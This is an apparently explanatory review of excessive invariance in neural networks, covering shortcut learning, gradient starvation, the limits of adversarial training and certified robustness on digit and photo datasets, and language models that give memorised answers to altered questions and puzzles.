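Training can stop at one clue, as information theory implies, because an example changes the network less as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. With two classes, the push that an example gives to the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The push is therefore fifty times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Once the network has quickly learned a feature that classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example provides little push to learn a slower feature.

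*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. It considers a class in which every member has one feature, only some also have a second, and neither feature occurs outside the class. The second feature therefore proves membership, yet the trained network doesn't confidently recognise an example that has only the second feature.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network trained to separate two crescents of points. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation didn't restore the curved boundary. The paper lists excessive invariance among the consequences of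 this effect. It also proves, for a simplified network that behaves as a linear function of its parameters, that strengthening one of two coupled features weakens the network's response to the other.

If the training objective causes the problem, an objective that covers the whole input should help. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) trained models to estimate how probable an input is given each label, then chose the label that made the input most probable. Such a model has to learn more than one clue because it must account for everything in the input. On Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates whether a bird is a land or water species, accuracy on the hardest group of pictures rose from 32.2% to 79.4%. The method also beat ordinary training on the shifted or hardest cases of four other benchmarks, though on one of them, a set of online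 comments, overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The generative models had different architectures from the classifiers they beat, so the objective may not explain all of the improvement.

### When the data can't settle the question

Sometimes the training data contain no reason to prefer the right rule. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove a short theorem about such cases. Let L(D, w) be the answer that a learning algorithm gives to an input w after training on the dataset D, and let τ be some transformation of inputs, such as swapping two letters. Suppose that

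1. transforming both the training data and the test input leaves the answer unchanged: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), and
2. transforming the training data gives back the same data: τ(D) = D.

Then the algorithm can't tell w from τ(w):

L(D, τ(w))
= L(τ(D), τ(w)), by the second condition,
= L(D, w), by the first.

Their example is a made-up language in which AA, GG and LL are good words and AG, LM and GL are bad ones. Most people who see this list will say that YY is good and YZ is bad. Let τ swap Y and Z whenever either is the second letter of a word. If neither letter occurs in the training words, τ does not change the training data, and a learner that meets the first condition must give YY and YZ the same rating.

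Whether a neural network meets the first condition depends on how it receives the letters. In one-hot encoding, each letter has its own input, which is 1 when the letter is present and 0 otherwise. Exchanging two letters then has the same effect as exchanging two columns of weights in the first layer. Both columns start with random weights from the same distribution, and training preserves this symmetry. A single network may still rate YY above YZ by chance, but over many random starts the ratings of the two words have the same distribution.

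Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained small networks with one to three hidden layers, 40 times each. With one-hot encoding, the networks learned the training words almost perfectly but showed no sign of the rule on words with Y and Z. A second encoding represented each letter as a pattern of three active inputs out of 26, so new letters shared inputs with familiar ones. With this encoding, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, but their performance was far from perfect.

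The theorem also applies to the fruit model. If yellow and long are coded as 1, and red and round as 0, the training data contain only (1, 1) for bananas and (0, 0) for tomatoes, so swapping colour and shape changes nothing. A learner that treats the two inputs alike must give a red banana (0, 1) and a yellow tomato (1, 0) the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding a single red banana to the training data breaks the symmetry. Brugiapaglia and colleagues point out that the richer a dataset is, the fewer transformations leave it unchanged.

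### The pull of simple features

A network can detect colour in a photograph from a few pixels, but it has to combine many pixels to detect shape. When either feature is enough to classify the training images, this difference can determine which one the network learns to use.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Shape, size and position all identified the class, but the network classified by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved.

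The most extreme demonstration comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked two pictures into one. The first class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the second a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone. Replacing the vehicle with a random one from either class left even their scores practically unchanged, although one of the networks could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it had nothing else to go by. (A 0 above a truck has no right answer, so this is evidence of an unused feature, not of a mistake.)

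In another of their experiments, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of several more complex features allowed 100%. Small networks still relied on the simple feature alone and stayed at about 95%. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this preference for simple features in networks with one hidden layer, but only conjecture that it holds more widely.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) replace the vague word "simple" with two measurable properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They gave a ResNet18 images of a circle and a square, whose colours each partly predicted the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied too heavily on its colour, even if the square's colour predicted the class better. On the Waterbirds dataset, shrinking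 the background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising the birds. In their synthetic data, deeper networks were more biased towards available features, while linear models, which compute only a weighted sum of their inputs, were nearly unbiased.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on data in which one input always matched the label and another, ten times larger, matched it in only 90% of examples. The other 298 inputs were noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but it was strongly biased toward the larger input and got less than 40% right on test data in which that input was usually wrong.

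The larger input needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, and this training method favours solutions with small weights. The roughly 100 exceptions would normally reduce the model's reliance on the larger input, but the model had used their noise to memorise them. The two findings are compatible because the classes in Hermann's synthetic data overlap and there is no noise to memorise. In that case a linear model has a single best solution, and enlarging an input only shrinks its weight.

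More data can change which rule wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits for each of the N examples because its predictions are imperfect:

cost = L + N × D

Suppose a colour rule has L = 100 and D = 0.3, while a shape rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0. The colour rule has the lower total until there are 3,000 examples, after which the shape rule does. But if colour were a perfect clue, as the planted pixel is, its D would also be 0, and the colour rule would keep the lower total however much similar data was added.

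Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits and found that the dataset size at which networks switched features closely followed the prediction (a correlation of 0.98). More data didn't always help. When the images also carried small watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive, networks first relied on the digit's shape, then switched to the watermarks as the number of examples grew.

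Two other recent papers suggest that networks can escape the preference for simple features. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that gradient starvation can work in favour of the right feature. Once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it contribute little to the training signal, so the few counterexamples dominate. In capable models, this can be enough to overcome the shortcut. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the stacked digits and vehicles again and, by selecting a network's top-ranked features, obtained networks that do use the vehicles.

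The preference for simple functions is not always a fault. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that it stems from the ReLU activation function by letting networks learn a replacement. On several tasks the replacement favoured more complex functions and worked better, but on image classification it was nearly identical to the ReLU.

### Which explanations hold for large pretrained models?

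The proofs cover linear models, networks with one hidden layer, and simplified versions of larger networks. Most of the experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Hermann and colleagues found the same effect of backgrounds in networks pretrained on ImageNet, but those networks are also small by current standards.

The theorem on invariant learners is the hardest result to apply to language models. Their training data contains every common letter and word in many contexts, so swapping them would almost always change the data. The theorem is still relevant to symbols that don't appear in the training data.

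The argument about cross-entropy applies in part to language models. They also train on cross-entropy, but during pretraining the "label" is each next piece of text, so a model that ignored most of the content would predict badly. In this respect pretraining resembles the training of Li and colleagues' generative classifiers, whose text version was a small language model. Marty and colleagues add that pretraining may make complex features easier to use later, though they didn't test this. Pretrained models can still rely on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite the finding that BERT, an early pretrained language model, beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by looking for the word "not".

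The best evidence on larger models concerns fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower dataset. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts such as which country a city belongs to. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, so a model could identify a prompt's subject from its grammar. The researchers then replaced key words with synonyms or antonyms.

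| Instruction-tuned OLMo-2 | Original answer after synonyms | Original answer after antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 91% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 91% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 93% | 93% |

Reversing the meaning made almost no difference, and the largest model was no better than the smallest. But keeping the facts and using a sentence pattern from another subject area lowered accuracy by 37 to 54 percentage points. Although the models had trained on trillions of words before fine-tuning, they had become both oversensitive to grammar and excessively invariant to meaning.

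Shaib and colleagues built this dataset to contain a perfect shortcut, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training data contain one. Antonyms made more of a difference without the special fine-tuning. When judging the sentiment of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer 85% of the time after synonym substitutions and 46% after antonym substitutions. The researchers see signs of the same reliance on grammar in this model and in GPT-4o. But an antonym can turn a question into nonsense, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", and a model that answers "France" may have ignored the odd word or treated it as a mistake.

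## Does training against adversarial examples make models ignore more?

Ordinary training lets a network ignore a feature by never rewarding it for using that feature. Adversarial training goes further and rewards the network for keeping its answer when the picture changes. For each training image x with label y, an algorithm searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and the network learns to answer y for the altered image too:

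min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and ε for the radius, the largest change allowed. The search can miss some adversarial examples, so a better attack may still succeed. A certified defence adds a proof that no change within the radius can alter the network's answer to a given image.

Both methods need a measure of how big a change is. Common choices are the number of pixels that change, the largest change to any single pixel, and the straight-line distance between the two images. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and unless another measure is named, a radius of 0.3 means no pixel changes by more than 0.3. As with the goldfinch and the pineapple, none of these measures depends on what the picture shows.

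### Why no single radius works

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people give an image x a different label. If the training radius is larger than ε*(x), the network learns to keep its answer on at least one image where the right answer has changed. If the radius is smaller, some harmless changes probably lie outside it, and training doesn't protect against them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a network trained this way has to trade one kind of error for the other.

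Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with a photograph of a tennis ball. A nearly invisible change to it had a straight-line size of 24.3. Another change, which removed the ball and left a strawberry, had a size of only 23.2. A radius of 25 protects the network against the invisible change but also trains it to ignore the missing ball. A radius of 23 avoids that, but leaves the invisible change uncovered. A radius of 24 has both drawbacks. (They concede that the label is ambiguous, because the picture contains two objects.)

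Too large a radius makes an error certain, since one answer can't be right for both the ball and the strawberry. When the radius is too small, the network may still avoid an error by ignoring harmless changes that it wasn't trained on. So the argument doesn't show that every classifier must make one of the two errors. A perfect classifier would make neither, but adversarial training would penalise it for changing its answer within some of the larger radii.

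A better measure of distance would remove the conflict. Ideally, any picture of a dog would be closer to every other picture of a dog than to any picture of something else. The proof that such a measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier takes two steps:

1. Suppose we have the measure. Keep one labelled example of each class, and give every new picture the label of the nearest example. The example from the right class is always the nearest, so this method never makes a mistake.
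2. Suppose instead that we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two pictures as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This measure meets the requirement.

The requirement is very strict, though. The lemma doesn't rule out an imperfect measure that works much better than comparing pixels.

### Redrawing digits

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues needed networks that were robust to fairly large changes, and at the time these existed only for MNIST, the handwritten digits. Their sparse attack, which changes as few pixels as possible, works like this:

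1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits from other classes.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits slightly, and pick the result that is closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ by more than 0.5, and sort them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a generative network to score how plausible each result is as a digit.

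Successful attacks changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. A second attack blends the digit towards one from another class as far as a radius of 0.3 or 0.4 allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. None of these methods uses the network being tested, so the same images can test any network.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

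| Type of change | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| Sparse, automated | 55% |
| Radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The paper's counts for the sparse attack add up to 107 digits out of 100: 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus. The 2019 paper, by the same five researchers, gives 48, 34 and 18. So 48 is probably the number of digits with a new label that met the 70% threshold for agreement, and 55 may include digits on which a smaller share of raters agreed.

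The next table shows how often each network gave the new label to digits that people had relabelled. ABS and Binary-ABS are robust classifiers built on generative models. An asterisk marks changes that the defence was not designed to resist. On unaltered digits, every network agreed with people 99% of the time.

| Network | Sparse attack | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
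| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, radius 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Defence against sparse changes | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Adversarially trained, straight-line distance 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

The undefended network scores highest in every column, but the size of its lead depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the robust networks had the same scores on the sparse attack as they do here, but a different undefended baseline reached only 54%, slightly below two of the robust networks. The column for radius 0.3 covers only 21 digits, so the ResNet's 33% is seven digits.

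Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained networks with the same architecture at radii from 0 to 0.4, and the larger the radius, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a small convolutional network, whose accuracy on the handmade digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9% with adversarial training.

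The argument about the radius can't explain why excessive invariance extends further than robustness in this series. A network trained at 0.2 has almost no protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3 (it gets 6% right), but it is already worse than an undefended network on decisive changes of that size.

### What the certificate proves

The networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested included one whose developers had proved that it correctly classified at least 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change within a radius of 0.4.

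On the 100 automated examples at that radius, the network gave the digit's original label 96% of the time, much as one would expect from the proof. But its labels matched people's on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade examples, they matched on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

These figures follow almost directly from the human study. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with people on about 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

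The proof is correct. For each certified digit x with label y, it establishes that

G(x*) = y for every x* within 0.4 of x,

where G(x*) is the network's predicted class. What a user wants is G(x*) = o(x*), the answer that people would give. The two statements are equivalent only if people would answer y throughout the radius, which nobody had proved, and which the handmade digits show to be false for most of the digits tried. Where a person can turn a certified 3 into a 5 within the radius, the certificate in fact guarantees that the network will get the 5 wrong.

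The same problem affects a very simple classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Since nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, rounding barely reduces accuracy and cancels most changes smaller than 0.5. But as the 2019 paper shows, a 1 and a 4 that look completely different to a person can become identical after rounding, for instance if the extra strokes of the 4 are a grey just below 0.5.

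### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore such changes and still classify ordinary digits well, partly because MNIST contains only centred, straightened, nearly black-and-white digits. If no two training digits with different labels lie within the radius of each other, the training data contain no counterexample to the rule that the answer should stay constant within that radius.

That explains how a network can fit the training digits, but not why it also does well on new ones. For it to do so, the data must contain features that predict the label and withstand large changes, but that people don't use. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example. In handwriting generally, this number is presumably a weak predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel barely affect it.

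They make the idea precise with an artificial task. First draw z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then generate the features:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are noisy numbers with mean z/√d and variance k

The oracle labels each example by the sign of x₁ alone. In the real world, k is large, and at k = 100, x₂ has the right sign only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. But datasets leave out unusual cases, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ has the right sign about 95.5% of the time.

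Consider a classifier that uses only the sign of x₂, and an input with z = +1:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Oracle | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.6 subtracted from x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.6 subtracted from x₁ | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

No change smaller than 1 can reverse the sign of x₂, so the classifier keeps its 95.5% accuracy at a radius of 0.99 (ignoring a little label noise in the model). By the usual measure, it is extremely robust. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ reverses the correct label, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input.

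Adversarial training at that radius favours this classifier. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can set the sign of x₁, so x₁ no longer helps lower the training loss, even though it is the only feature that determines the oracle's label.

Tramèr and colleagues include the remaining features to explain oversensitivity. With d = 10,000, each has a mean of 0.01, and shifting them all by 0.02 reverses their combined evidence without affecting the oracle. They claim that the most accurate classifier depends on these features and is therefore fragile. This part of the proof appears to be mistaken. As they define the task, x₁ alone gives the best possible guess at the label, even with label noise, so the most accurate classifier can ignore everything else. They mention a variant in which x₁ is hard to learn, which would avoid the problem. The result about x₂ holds either way.

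### Partial remedies on the digits

If features like x₂ cause the problem, randomising them during training should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each digit before changing its pixels. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. They were also harder to train at large radii, as one would hope, because the attacker can produce digits there that people would relabel. But the networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

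Rauter and colleagues tried adding digits that had undergone a decisive change to the training data, with labels from ten human raters.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks, radius 0.3 | Handmade decisive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then decisive changes | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

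Training on decisive changes and ordinary attacks together gave the best balance, although the resulting model handled decisive changes worse than an ordinarily trained model and ordinary attacks worse than an adversarially trained one. Further training with labels from the attack algorithm instead of human labels lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9%. The algorithm's labels are unreliable because it often fails to change what people see.

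### Robust networks can also be closer to human perception

The year before Tramèr's paper, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) reported what sounds like the opposite result in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, or robust, version on photographs. As in the earlier attack on ResNet152, they adjusted one photograph's pixels, this time until its activations in the second-to-last layer came close to those of another photograph. The adjusted picture still looked like the first photograph when they used the ordinary network, but it came to resemble the second when they used the robust one. This also worked for objects from classes the robust network had never trained on. When the researchers limited the size of the adjustment, they got a close match on the robust network only once the limit was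 far larger than the radius used in training. This suggests that, for the robust network, pictures must look similar to produce similar activations.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different outputs. Engstrom and colleagues require two images to match in thousands of activations, while Tramèr and colleagues only require the same predicted class. Suppose a network's activations record how far a digit has changed from a 3 into a 5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and people switch their answer at 0.5. If the network switches at 0.8, it labels a digit at 0.6 as a 3, which is excessive invariance. But its activations still distinguish that digit from one at 0.1. Better features don't guarantee that the boundary between classes is in the right place, and adversarial training with too large a radius pushes the boundary outwards.

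The size of the radius matters too. Engstrom and colleagues trained with a small radius, whereas a limit of 0.4 per pixel lets a person redraw most digits. The metamer and level-set experiments on photographs are consistent with this. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but one robust network also stayed confident over a larger region of images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a more global view. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

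(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Two directions with equal variance give 2, and variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, each made of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class. Across 18 networks, it fell as robustness rose, down to about 250, and a few images from the most robust networks were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

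So robust networks accept much less nonsense, though still far more than people do. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because robust networks are less confident in general (60–70% on test images they classify correctly), so a fixed 90% threshold excludes more of their answers. It also covers only images that started as noise, and a network can reject most of those and still miss a small change that turns one object into another.

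### What happens on natural images?

Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off to appear in photographs once networks became robust enough, and it now has, at least in part, on CIFAR-10. The usual radius for that dataset is 8/255. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe changes of that size as imperceptible. At 16/255, one of their altered frogs looks partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still requires the network to answer "frog". Doubling the radius lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.1% to 64.9% with one common method, and by 5 to 9 points with three others.

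Addepalli and colleagues alternate between two kinds of altered picture during training. When a measure of perceptual similarity indicates that the picture still looks the same, they train the network to keep its answer. For stronger changes, they train it to match a blend of its own predictions for the original and for a heavily altered version. This improved robustness at both radii. But the method uses the network's own predictions in place of human judgement, so a network that already ignores a decisive change will be partly trained to keep ignoring it. They didn't measure whether the network responded to such changes.

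Even 8/255 is too large for some pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of 10,000 test pictures, a record at the time. They showed the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled it to three members of their team and to GPT-4. By their criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of these, or about 280, most of the human raters chose the same label as the network.

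In those 280 cases, the attack had apparently changed what the picture showed, and the network had responded correctly. The benchmark still counted these responses as failures, and a network that kept the old label would have scored higher. The standard test of robustness therefore rewards some excessive invariance. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team, but the examples they published are hard to dismiss. The result also supports Engstrom's view that fooling a very robust network often requires a change that people can see.

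*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent comparison with people on photograph-like images. The researchers used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with individual participants 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants agreed with them 85.0–86.8% of the time.

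The average of about 50% follows from the test's design. Whenever two networks give opposite answers and a person has to pick one of them, exactly one network agrees with the person, so the average over the four had to be 50%. It is more informative that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The boundaries of robust networks are therefore still in different places from people's, but the study doesn't show how much of the difference is excessive invariance, because it didn't start from a correctly classified picture and change it.

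Brain recordings provide similar evidence. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with activity in macaques' visual cortex. It found that the networks closely resembled one another but were no more similar to the macaques' brains than ordinary networks were.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searched for the largest visible changes to a picture that left the network's label unchanged. The resulting pictures looked like coloured noise, and adversarial training did nothing to prevent this. Borji reports a correlation of about zero between ordinary robustness and resistance to this attack, but the attack succeeded practically every time, so there was hardly any resistance to measure. Like late-stage metamers, these pictures don't meet the narrower definition.

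For larger models, the evidence is indirect. Several groups have adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, the encoder trained on captioned pictures. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that this makes the encoder much less sensitive to random pixel noise. That is the intended effect, and it doesn't show whether the encoder also ignores decisive details. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested the models on natural variations in pictures, across classification, segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture) and questions about images. The fine-tuned version of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases. A loss of useful detail could explain this, but so could a general loss of accuracy from the fine-tuning.

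*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) relates the trade-off to a result of its own, but attributes the problem to a mismatch between how strongly a model reacts to a change and how uncertain it is. On that view, a model might be allowed to keep its answer after an ambiguous edit as long as its confidence drops. None of these studies trains the same large model at several radii and tests each version on small changes that people agree are decisive, which was the most informative part of the MNIST work.

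## Do language models notice when a question has changed?

The earliest tests for excessive invariance in language models deleted words from the input. In 2018, Feng and colleagues used a method called input reduction to strip an input down to a few words without changing a model's prediction. Welbl and colleagues point out that the remaining words usually don't form a natural sentence, so it's unclear what the model should do with them. A model that keeps its old answer therefore hasn't clearly made a mistake.

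### Swapping names until the old answer gets stronger

Welbl and colleagues replaced words instead of deleting them, so that the result was usually still a proper question. They tested BERT Large after training it on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset with more than 43,000 questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. The model could therefore reply "no answer", and had practised doing so. The search works like this:

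1. Take a question that the model answers, such as "When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?"
2. Replace a name with others of the same type, up to a fixed number of candidates, drawn at random from a list of about 5,000.
3. Stop if any altered question makes the model more confident in its old answer: P(old answer | altered question) > P(old answer | original question).
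4. Otherwise, keep the five most promising questions and swap again, for up to six rounds.

One successful result was "When did Tuvalu withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" The condition in step 3 is stricter than necessary, because a model that keeps its old answer with slightly less confidence has also missed the change.

With 32 candidates per step, the search succeeded on 44.0% of the questions that BERT Large answered, and with 256 it succeeded on 54.7%. The larger search can try up to 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 altered questions for each original and needs only one success, so these figures don't show how often the model would miss a randomly chosen swap.

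A second version of the search could replace any word with another of the same part of speech, for instance turning "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" into "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" A small search succeeded on more than 60% of questions and a large one on 95%. But Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successes of each kind and found that many of the altered questions were flawed.

| Altered question | Name swaps | Word swaps |
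|---|---|---|
| Valid: needs a different answer or none | 84% | 51% |
| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
| Contains a grammatical error | 6% | 10% |
| Still has the same right answer | 5% | 15% |

Multiplying the highest success rates by the valid shares gives about 46% for name swaps and 48% for word swaps. Word swaps were therefore probably not much more effective. (The estimate is rough, because a question with a flawed success may also have a valid one.)

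BERT was more vulnerable on questions where it was less confident. Its confidence averaged 72.9% on questions where the search found a successful swap and 83.8% on the rest. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, had a lower error rate of 34.5% under the largest search. The search also found a successful swap for BERT on 90.7% of the questions RoBERTa failed, but only 17.5% of the exact swaps found for RoBERTa worked on BERT.

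### Training on altered questions

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to keep the same answer when an image is slightly altered. Welbl and colleagues instead trained BERT to reply "no answer" when a question was altered. In one version, called data augmentation, they altered questions at random. In the other, they searched throughout training for alterations that fooled the current model.

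| Training | Error rate, 32 candidates | Error rate, 256 candidates | Exact answers, answerable questions | Correct, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 54.7% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Random alterations added | 4.5% | 18.9% | 66.1% | 80.7% |
| Searched alterations added | 11.0% | 28.3% | 69.0% | 77.1% |

Both methods also worked against names that were absent from the training data, with error rates of 20.7% and 23.8% compared with 51.7% for ordinary training. Overall accuracy hardly changed because gains on unanswerable questions offset losses on answerable ones. Some of the improvement may come from the model responding "no answer" more often.

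Another experiment suggests that the model did learn to read questions more closely. The researchers trained the smaller BERT Base on passages that contained only one number, date or person, so it could answer "How many…?" by picking out the only number. They then tested it on passages with several candidates. Adding altered questions to the training data raised its score for overlap with the right numerical answer from 48.0% to 58.9%. The test questions all had answers, so the model couldn't have gained by declining to answer more often. The shortcut still lowered its score, though, since a model trained without this bias scored 80.5%.

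### Familiar puzzles with different answers

Language models are trained on text from the internet, which includes many well-known puzzles and their solutions. If someone changes such a puzzle, a model may give the memorized answer to the original.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each as little as possible to make the answer obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles". In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof takes some work. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving every chameleon maroon.

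| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

All ten models tested did worse on the easier version. Human graders also looked for material carried over from the original puzzle. Of o1's 97 solutions, 39 were wrong, and 32 of those contained carried-over material, including 22 that reproduced the original solution almost exactly. Some of its correct solutions had the same problem. o1 correctly answered "yes" to the chameleon puzzle, but it adapted the original proof instead of using the simpler argument that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

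*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants, in which numbers or conditions were changed so that the old answer was no longer correct. The models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, human graders scored o3 at 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4% and GPT-4o at 29.5%. Five small open models scored between 22% and 50%.

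The paper states that people do much better but gives no human score. The best comparison is the set of altered riddles by Fascendini and colleagues, on which people got 80.5%, so a perfect score is probably too high a standard. Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room with a "fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the classic version, the lions have starved to death. The answer key lists the fireplace room as safest because the fire is in a fireplace, which not everyone would accept.

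### Not read, overridden or corrected?

A model that gives the old answer to a changed question may have missed the change. Or it may have detected the change but followed the remembered solution anyway, or treated the change as a typo and answered the question the user seemed to intend. Correcting an apparent typo isn't always wrong, since users do make them, but the model should mention the correction in its answer.

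To test the influence of memory, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles, changing the setting but keeping the logic. The chameleons, for example, became fans of Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions, by between 5 percentage points (o3) and 19 (GPT-4o). So the familiar wording does mislead them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models still got between 20% and 52% of the rewritten problems wrong.

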